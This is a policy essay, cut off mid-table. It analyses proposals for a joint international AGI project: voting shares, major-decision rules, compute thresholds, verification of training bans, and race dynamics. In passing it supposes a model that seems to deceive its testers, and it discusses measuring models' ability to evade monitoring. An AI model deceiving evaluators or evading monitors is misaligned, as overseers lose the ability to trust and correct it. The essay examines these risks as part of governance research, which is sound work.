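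The plan does not divide the 15% among the eight allies. An equal split would give each about 1.9%, but if shares followed the size of their economies, New Zealand would have a small fraction of 1%. It would then have no seat on the board of governors, which requires more than 1% of the investment. Intelsat let small members combine their shares to qualify for a joint seat, and MacAskill could easily copy that rule.

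Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes. According to the main text of Forethought's note, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. MacAskill does not explain this difference, which may be an oversight, but it greatly changes the allies' position.

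MacAskill does not work out the results of these rules, but his figures are enough to calculate them. If governments bought the whole 23% and countries in good standing also voted, the United States would have 52 of 100 votes, enough to win every ordinary vote even if every other government opposed it.

The United States would hold 52 votes, 14.7 short of the 66.7 needed for a major decision. The eight other founders would together hold 15, so all nine could pass a major decision with a third of a vote to spare. If one of those eight with an average share refused, the rest would need votes from outside the founding group. All members other than the United States would together hold 48 votes, so they could not pass a major decision without it.

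Blocking a major decision is much harder for the eight allies, which supplied the chips and some of the money. Under the draft treaty alone, opponents need more than 33.3 votes, and the allies have 15. Even if all the non-founders voted together, including later investors, they would have only 33 votes and would narrowly lose to the founders.

The United States could also reach two thirds without any of its allies by combining the 10 votes of countries in good standing with 4.7 from later buyers. Those votes might not be hard to find. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* describes vote-trading as common and largely unregulated, and notes that poor countries have more reason to sell because a payment is worth more to them. Cheap access to advanced models could be an attractive payment.

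Under the main text's additional test, six of the nine founders would also have to agree to a major decision, so any four could block it, whatever their shares. The United States would need five allies, and New Zealand's consent would count as much as Japan's. In effect, a major decision would have to pass two votes, one among investors, weighted by share, and one among founders, with one vote each. The founders' vote provides nearly all of the allies' protection, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

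### When the United States would need nobody

The calculation so far assumes that every share carries a vote, but companies and individuals may buy non-voting shares. Each share they hold reduces the total number of votes and so increases the weight of every government that votes. Unsold shares have the same effect.

If all of the 23% is unsold or in private hands, only 77 votes remain. The United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5%. That is more than two thirds, so under the draft treaty it could pass any major decision without a partner.

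The draft does not make clear whether countries in good standing can vote. If they cannot, the result is worse for the allies. The draft explicitly denies votes only to companies and individuals, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for outsiders.

| Who votes besides the nine founders | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
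| Countries in good standing, and governments holding all of the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Governments holding all of the 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The situation at the beginning would normally resemble the last two rows. MacAskill wants to sell the 23% in stages to finance successive training runs, so little or none of it would have been sold by then. At that stage, members would probably also choose the company that builds AGI and agree on the first version of the rules it must follow.

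Purchases by other governments would end the problem by pushing the United States below two thirds of the vote. The amount they must buy depends on whether countries in good standing vote. If those countries vote, other governments need to buy only a little more than one percentage point. If they do not, other governments must buy more than 11 percentage points, close to half of everything on offer.

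The United States would have some power to delay this. The timing of share sales is not on the list of major decisions, so an ordinary vote would presumably settle it, and the United States could favour companies over governments. Turning away a government that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision, but the United States would win that vote too as long as it had two thirds of the votes.

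Some readings of the text would avoid the problem. The summary in the main text says that the United States "gets 52% of votes", which could mean a fixed share of the votes and not just of the equity. The other voting governments would then divide the remaining 48%, and the United States would always need 14.7 percentage points from them. If only the nine founders voted, it would need support from allies holding a little under a third of the non-American votes.

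The two-thirds threshold could also be read as a share of all equity, including non-voting shares. The United States would again need 14.7 points. But if only the founders could vote, those points would have to come from the allies' 15, and any ally with more than a third of a point could block every major decision. The project would therefore start with a rule close to unanimity, which the United States would probably refuse.

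The best solution is to put the founders' test into the treaty, because it does not depend on who has bought shares or how they are counted. If the United States rejected a vote by head, Intelsat's formula would be a reasonable substitute, since it required the votes in favor to exceed the largest member's share by a set margin, however large that share was. A 12.5-point margin would require the United States to find partners even if it held 67.5% of the votes.

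### What counts as a major decision

Forethought's draft treaty classes these decisions as major:

- which company develops AGI
- constraints on the model specification, the document that states how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it follows
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to transfer intellectual property and the right to commercialise it to private companies
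- whether to exclude a willing member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the organisation's agreements

The model specification may be the most important of these. MacAskill gives the example of a constraint that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. If a simple majority of the board could change this, the United States could redirect the AGI's loyalty to itself, so a supermajority is essential. Even that may not be enough, because no specification can foresee every case, and somebody has to tell the system what to do when the document is unclear. Forethought expects that the most obvious arrangement would give the governing board the final say. If the board settled unclear cases by simple majority, the United States could decide what the agreed constraints meant in practice.

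Several equally important decisions would not need a two-thirds vote, including starting or pausing a training run and using a model for AI research inside the project before deploying it. Budgets are not on the list either, although they were on Intelsat's. The list also leaves out changes to the compute threshold, which the project may make, and permission to exceed it. Unless members treated these two decisions as enforcement, the United States could approve its own companies' applications to exceed the threshold and refuse everyone else's.

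The responsible scaling policy could fill some of these gaps, but approving it would depend on the same vote count. If the policy came to a vote while most of the 23% was unsold, the United States could write it alone under the draft treaty. Someone would also have to decide whether a model had reached one of the policy's limits, and the draft does not classify that as a major decision.

The proposal also does not state who decides whether a question is major. Under Intelsat's 1973 rules, the chairman decided whether a matter was substantive or procedural, and a two-thirds vote could overrule him. If a simple majority made that decision in the AGI project, the United States could classify a disputed question as ordinary and then win the vote on it.

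Enforcing the treaty requires two thirds of the votes, which the other members never have without the United States. They could therefore take no formal action against the United States if it broke the treaty, while it might be able to act against any of them. The founders' test in the main text would stop the United States from punishing an ally alone, but it would not help the allies punish the United States. Intelsat's founders agreed to set up an impartial tribunal for legal disputes. An AGI treaty could do the same, or bar the accused member from voting on its own case.

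Allies might also want a **right to leave**. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans suggest that weak states join organisations dominated by strong ones if they can leave freely, which protects them against later policy changes. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those that did not require unanimous decisions. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, after paying what they owed and a share of the cost of existing contracts.

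MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Adding one would be easy, but it would protect the allies less than Intelsat's clause protected its members. A country that left Intelsat could still make telephone calls by cable, but a country that left the only lawful AGI project would lose its votes and profits, and would still face the ban on training frontier models if it wanted to trade in AI products. Leaving would put real pressure on the other members only if the departing country could take something they needed, such as its data centres or its part of the encrypted weights. The main text requires at least six founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, but the draft treaty omits that rule too.

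### Why not count people?

MacAskill wants voting weights that are unequal and fixed. Forethought argues for fixing them because, if votes followed population, the country whose population grew fastest could take over the project. After AGI, a country might grow its population very quickly by running more copies of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers.

The reasoning holds for any formula that a member can manipulate, even if these possibilities sound remote. Digital citizens would be harder to handle, because a government with enough chips could presumably create millions of them before a board meeting. Fixed national weights would not solve the same problem within each country. If digital people could vote in Canada, the party that copied its supporters fastest could control Canada's share of the project.

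Giving each state one vote would avoid the problem, since population would not matter. Forethought objects that this would give small countries far too much power. About 100 of them would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Equal votes would also make an agreement with the United States much less likely. American negotiators kept the UN and developing countries out of the Intelsat talks partly because they expected demands for equal votes.

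Neither argument leads to 52%. The danger of runaway growth is a reason not to update the voting weights automatically, but members could still set them by population when they signed. The United States has about 45% of the nine founders' combined population but would have 78% of their votes under MacAskill's plan. If the project included every country and divided votes by population, the American share would be about 4%.

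Population can be part of a workable voting rule, as it is in the European Union. The EU's Council passes many laws if at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's people, vote in favor. At least four members must oppose a law to block it, so the three largest cannot do so alone. An AGI project could use the same kind of double test, with population figures fixed at the start.

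MacAskill defends the American majority, like his list of founders, as feasible. The allies might well accept a small share of the votes. Forethought points out that Britain and the Netherlands both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3% and 1% of the votes. But votes in a development bank are usually about loans, and the same governments might demand far more protection in a project that could decide their security.

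Fixed weights also become outdated, and the countries that benefit from them have little reason to change them. Votes in the World Bank follow ownership shares, which originally matched what members paid, but the United States now has more influence than its current payments would justify. At the International Monetary Fund, changing the shares requires 85% of the votes, and only the United States can block a change alone. It could also block amendments alone in MacAskill's project, where they would require two thirds of the votes.

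His remedy is the deadline for replacing the first agreement. The draft does not specify what happens if members fail to agree on a successor, or whether the formal votes would still bind anyone by then. Intelsat's first agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it. The members had aimed for 1 January 1970 but did not make the change until February 1973, and the United States kept its majority for the extra three years. An AGI treaty could instead give the United States a reason to agree on time by lowering its share automatically on a fixed date, say to Intelsat's 40%, unless the members had already agreed on something else.

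## Must all other frontier work stop, and could the ban hold?

A joint project would not need to stop all other AI work, but it would have to race its strongest rivals unless it restrained them. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both limit outsiders' training compute, and MAGIC's limit is a thousand times lower. Governments could probably enforce a limit on very large training runs for a few years, because those runs need thousands of specialised chips. Enforcement would get harder as developers learned to reach the same capability with less compute, so a ban meant to last decades would have to restrict research as well as training.

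### Why a joint project would want a monopoly

Suppose the project's newest model seems to be deceiving its testers, and the scientists want six months to find out why. A private company three months behind would reach the same capability halfway through the pause, perhaps without noticing the problem. The project would then have to cut its investigation short or let a less careful developer take the lead. Miotti wants a global limit on training compute so that MAGIC can do its research "without getting locked into a dangerous race".

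In a note for Forethought, MacAskill gives two further reasons. A developer without rivals can postpone uses of AI that are profitable or militarily valuable but dangerous, and it can more easily protect its model weights. He thinks even a short-term monopoly would provide most of these benefits. A project far enough ahead of everyone else would have much the same freedom without a legal monopoly.

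### What a ban would cost

The main difficulty is that a ban has to work almost everywhere, because if only careful countries obeyed it, others would take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

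In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He prefers speed limits that would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control, along with efforts to coordinate with China. Amodei has an obvious interest in opposing a ban, which would close Anthropic's main business or turn the company into a contractor. But MacAskill also worries about countries that stay outside, so his plan cuts off AI-related trade with any that train frontier models without permission.

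A ban would also leave no alternative if the joint project failed. The project might choose a poor technical approach or become too bureaucratic to make decisions, and by then no company would have comparable models or an experienced team to take over. Outside scientists would also have no models of similar strength to check the project's claims against. These problems would add to the danger of giving whoever ran the project the power of a monopoly.

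Governments could keep the alternatives open longer by imposing exclusivity late. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allies and companies that would begin with a pilot project and increase its investment according to the results. It would absorb the remaining projects only after that, and agreements with adversaries would come last. This order is sensible if governments have many years, but if AGI is close, the partnership would spend the most dangerous period competing with the companies it was meant to absorb.

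### How a compute threshold works

A law against "frontier work" needs a measurable limit, and most proposals use training compute. Officials can estimate it before a run starts by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed the developer will achieve, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format. Ten thousand of them running at half that speed for 30 days would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training run.

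Compute is easier to police than algorithms or data because it depends on physical objects. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of electricity. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model in 2023.

The MAGIC proposal includes two thresholds for training runs. Developers whose runs exceed the lower "Frontier Threshold" would have to report them and accept close monitoring and regular audits by their national government. Training above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default for everyone except MAGIC. The proposal would ban runs above 10^24 operations, far fewer than GPT-4 took, but it gives no figure for the lower threshold.

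Cloud companies would do most of the enforcement at first. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because they already track the size of training runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service. That works when a developer rents its computers, but much less well for Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and would in effect be reporting on itself.

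Over the longer term, MAGIC's members would back up their export controls with a directory of AI chips. In 2023, most companies could buy these chips without anyone recording where they went. Hausenloy and colleagues expect controlling the chip supply to be harder than supervising cloud companies, but a ban that covers only rented computers would encourage developers to buy their own.

MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27 operations. A member could exceed it with the project's permission if inspectors could verify that the new model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This is more permissive than the main text of his plan, whose summary requires members to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. The draft is probably the better guide to his intentions, because it fits his later argument for restricting only the most dangerous kinds of AI.

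| | Limit on training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10^24 | Only MAGIC may train |
| Intelsat for AGI | 10^27, which the project may change | Others need permission and may not build AI that automates AI research |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10^24, with monitoring from 10^22 | Nobody may train |

### Testing the two numbers

The best evidence on these limits comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

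MacAskill's limit would have allowed all of those models by at least a tenfold margin. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure. He guessed that Anthropic's larger Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, still under the limit, and that a model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, the limit would have restricted none of Anthropic's 2026 models and would first affect the next generation.

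David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the frontier higher. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, which would put them at MacAskill's limit. Developers usually keep their figures secret, so a treaty would need to require disclosure before negotiators could choose a sensible number.

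MacAskill wrote his draft in January 2026, and the project could lower the limit once it existed. But the draft is meant to keep AI that automates AI research under joint control, and a company could now get a long way towards such AI without anyone's permission. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A limit that applies only to larger runs would not cover that kind of progress.

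MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations has the opposite problem. It would almost certainly have blocked every frontier model of 2026. It would also have blocked some models well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can already download the weights of both, and a limit on new training would not remove those copies.

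### How quickly a limit loses its force

A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as developers find more efficient ways to train. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one scale to compare models that had not been evaluated on the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given capability takes about a sixth as many operations a year later.

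At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Getting from 10^26 to 10^24 takes a hundredfold improvement, and the time needed is

log(100) ÷ log(6) = 2 ÷ 0.778 ≈ 2.6 years.

If governments adopted MAGIC's limit today and research continued as before, companies could legally train models as capable as many of the best 2026 models by mid-2029. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an older estimate of threefold gains a year, at which rate this would take about 4.2 years.

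Chips are getting cheaper as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with sixfold annual efficiency gains, that would cut the cost of reaching a given capability roughly 200-fold in 2.6 years. Many more organisations could then afford to break the ban, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

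The sixfold rate may overstate how fast small runs improve. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 operations but by only a tenth at 10^20. Gains that developers measure at the frontier would then transfer only partly to runs at 10^24. But progress sometimes comes in jumps, and those enforcing a ban might get no warning of the next one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at the older rate.

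### Lower the limit, or measure capability?

Both plans allow their limits to change, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's over time. To keep pace with sixfold gains a year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 after three years. Sixteen H100s running at half speed could complete a run of that size in about a week. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company or a university department could afford. Lowering the limit therefore works for a while, but the rule would come to cover many thousands of organisations instead of a few dozen.

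Even a moderate reduction in the threshold meets resistance. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as the threshold for regulation in California, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help well-funded laboratories. They disagree about rules for developers, and a ban at the same threshold would be far more contentious.

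Governments could instead base the limit on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at writing code or solving problems. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

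Kaplan welcomes the proposal but thinks loss alone misses too much. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access inside the companies.

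Tests like these are closer to what governments care about, but they can't be run until training has begun. A developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, but no one can reliably predict which dangerous abilities the model will have. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous systems before anyone has trained them, because controlling the use of a finished model requires much more intrusive monitoring. The best arrangement is probably a low compute threshold that triggers inspection, with tests during training to decide whether the run may continue. This would affect more developers than MacAskill's limit but forbid much less than MAGIC's.

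### Banning only the automation of AI research

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* expands on the narrower restriction in MacAskill's treaty. Differential development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that helpful ones come before dangerous ones. The note argues that most proposals for a joint project, including the author's own, would ban the most helpful frontier models along with the most dangerous.

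The joint project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim to build AI that can either meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. The note singles out AI research because a small lead could grow during an intelligence explosion into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate everyone else.

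Governments could enforce the ban in two ways. They could require permission for every training run above the threshold, and grant it only to trusted companies that accepted oversight. Or they could make it a crime to train the forbidden kind of AI, and leave companies to judge whether their runs were legal. The second option is less restrictive but riskier.

At the same time, governments would **encourage helpful AI**, such as systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer grants and prizes, promise to buy systems that met a set standard, or build them in the joint project. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could share these systems. Some systems, such as an AI that finds treaties both sides prefer, would help everyone even if a rival owned them.

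The note argues that the ban looks enforceable without a precise list of forbidden abilities, just as fraud is illegal although no law describes every kind. Few companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so the project could test each model repeatedly during training or place its own supervisors inside those companies. Cheating would bring severe penalties, possibly prison, while honest companies could still earn large profits from other kinds of AI.

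This argument depends on a high threshold. A limit of 10^27 keeps the number of companies small, but it would have let through most or all of the 2026 Claude models. A limit low enough to catch them would cover more companies, making intensive supervision of each one more expensive overall. Frontier companies have at least begun to accept embedded outsiders. Amodei reports that Anthropic now works with outside evaluators who are embedded in the company and have access much like an employee's.

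The author admits that it may be too difficult to write rules that cover every sufficiently dangerous ability, and to prevent third parties from easily turning a permitted model into a forbidden one, for instance with a little extra training. The author thinks the benefits of helpful AI could still justify a small increase in risk.

A third problem, which may be harder still, is that much of AI research is programming. A model that can write, test and repair complicated software for customers can do much of the same work for an AI laboratory. The ban would therefore threaten one of the most valuable uses of AI, and companies would have much more reason to evade it than the note assumes. It would be easier to restrict what companies do with such models internally, for example by limiting how many copies may work on AI research, but inspectors would then have to watch the companies' computers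 all year, not only during large training runs.

### Can governments verify a ban?

Recent proposals for verifying a ban begin with AI chips. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access, because devices that report reliably from inside the chip are not ready.

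This would do much more to stop large runs than small ones. Sixteen H100s at half speed would need four years to perform 10^24 operations, which is too long for anyone to secretly train a forbidden model on a single group of that size. But the same chips would need only about two weeks to reach 10^22, the level at which the treaty requires approval.

Research on better methods is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls that amount effectively undetectable, and the treaty would leave up to twice as much unmonitored. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the larger experiments that researchers need to find out which ideas still work at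 scale.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce restrictions on research, several of which have precedents. Inspectors have worked full time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and governments could similarly place auditors inside AI companies. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI systems could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets if nobody could trick the systems. Other ideas look weaker. The treaty against chemical weapons lets members demand inspections at short notice, but no member has ever done so, and scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

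It helps that few people could contribute to frontier research, tens of thousands at most by Scher's estimate. He expects a credible ban to cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch the 2.6 years calculated earlier to about 26. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue. Even so, a ban on research could do far more to preserve a compute limit than repeatedly lowering the limit.

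AI systems that can do AI research would complicate enforcement of a ban. Governments could monitor them more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal objections. But a secret project could run as many copies of them as its chips allowed, and whistleblowing depends on having human staff who might object.

Slowing the known companies is a more modest goal than stopping everyone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record everything its chips do and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the computing power serves customers. They think their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This approach would cover thousands of small experiments that a threshold on single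 runs ignores. It would not find a secret data centre, so a treaty would also need chip tracking.

### Banning without building

Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence without setting up a joint project to build it. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they want to halt progress before AGI can automate AI research. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make such systems safe. The halt might last decades. They mention a joint development project only as one possible condition for ending it, alongside several years of success in alignment research.

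The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, so that companies could not evade the ban by continuing to improve them. Approved training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an official list. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take other measures to disrupt a project that continued.

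A ban is easier to police in some ways if there is no joint laboratory. Any very large training run is then illegal, so inspectors who find one do not have to check whether it was authorised. There is also no authorised group of scientists discovering more efficient methods that might leak.

But such a treaty would offer countries fewer benefits. MAGIC promises its members new medicines and eventually safe general-purpose AI, while Scher and colleagues offer existing AI, narrow applications and protection from catastrophe. Their offer would appeal only to governments that already think the danger is extreme. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest that countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

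A joint project would give members an incentive to keep the ban but would not make enforcement much easier. MAGIC would need nearly the same inspectors, chip records and penalties as Scher and colleagues' treaty, and would also need to keep its own discoveries secret. Governments that could build that enforcement system could choose between developing AGI together and waiting. If they could not, a joint project would have to rely on a lead over its rivals, as MacAskill's plan partly does, and keep that lead long enough to use it.

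## Would one project be safer than several?

A single project would probably be safer than several if it included every serious competitor, because none of them would have to race the others. Merging only the Western developers would achieve much less, since one government could already slow most of them by law, and China might respond to the merger by speeding up. Either kind of merger would also make everyone depend on one organisation's security and judgement.

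### Why competition makes teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry about racing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

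Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 can win by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70% instead of 40%.

How much risk teams will take to win depends on how much they mind a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

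In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, and with *n* equally matched teams that happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

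*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the hostility halves the safety level. A higher µ makes the race safer, because cutting corners gains a team less when skill matters more.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

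| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full hostility (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, half hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, half hostility | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions. A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, is less discouraging about openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close.

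More teams make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. But when hostility between teams is at half its maximum, five teams are safer than two only if µ, which measures how much skill matters, is above about 3.8, and by then the risk of disaster is already down to about 5%.

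The model implies that teams should be encouraged to merge, but this follows almost directly from its assumptions. In the model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety, which removes all risk. The model leaves out incompetent monopolies, flaws that nobody knows how to find, and governments that could set a minimum safety level. It is good evidence that competition pushes teams towards carelessness, but it provides very little evidence about how dangerous a joint project would be.

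In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave the same way, a large lead could let a joint project be careful while making its pursuer more reckless.

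*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the analysis by modeling three companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research gradually reduces the danger. When the companies race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the improvement means little. The reasons for the improvement are more robust. Each company wants to win the market and bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe that its speed makes more likely.

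In this calculation, the three companies stay separate but obey the same speed limit, so the result supports a binding speed limit as much as a joint project. It gives little support to promises by individual companies to slow down, because when one does, the others slow only part of the way. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

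### Could regulation do the job instead?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that merging competitors is the best response to racing. They argue that government rules could restrain separate Western companies, and that competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merged project would lose these benefits, and its own teams might still race each other.

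Customers can tell when a model lies about their tax return, but not whether it would behave well in situations they never see, and the second kind of safety matters most for AGI. Competition therefore probably encourages safety research less than it encourages speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and that evidence is limited on whether the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Regulation will therefore have to be compulsory if it is to replace a merger.

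Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could approve any training run meant to produce a significantly more capable model, while companies kept competing within its limits. They admit that good regulation is hard to write for risks nobody has experienced. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% has much more reason to accept a merger that reduces racing even slightly.

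Their argument covers only projects that one government can regulate. Regulating American and Chinese developers together would require an agreement between the two countries, so the case for a single global project is stronger than the case for a single Western one. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI is an intermediate case. It would have nine founding countries, but nearly all the frontier work it replaced would be by American companies, which the US government could slow down without a treaty.

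China's response could cancel out the benefit. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a Western merger would lead China to merge its own projects, possibly more efficiently, and to try harder to steal model weights. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a merger would provoke a race that may not have started. They think China is not obviously talking or acting as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that even Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a government in a race. A Western project that openly aimed to build superintelligence first would make the West's intentions much clearer. However, Hadshar and Davidson accept that China might be unable to speed up by much, because it has far less computing power.

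### How a lead buys time

Speeding up can reduce racing if it gives a project a long enough lead to slow down later. The most valuable time to do so is probably between AI of roughly human ability and superintelligence, when the systems first become able to cause a global catastrophe. The following timeline uses invented dates to show how much time a leader would have:

| | Leader reaches human-level AI | Nearest rival reaches it | Longest pause before the rival catches up |
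|---|---|---|---|
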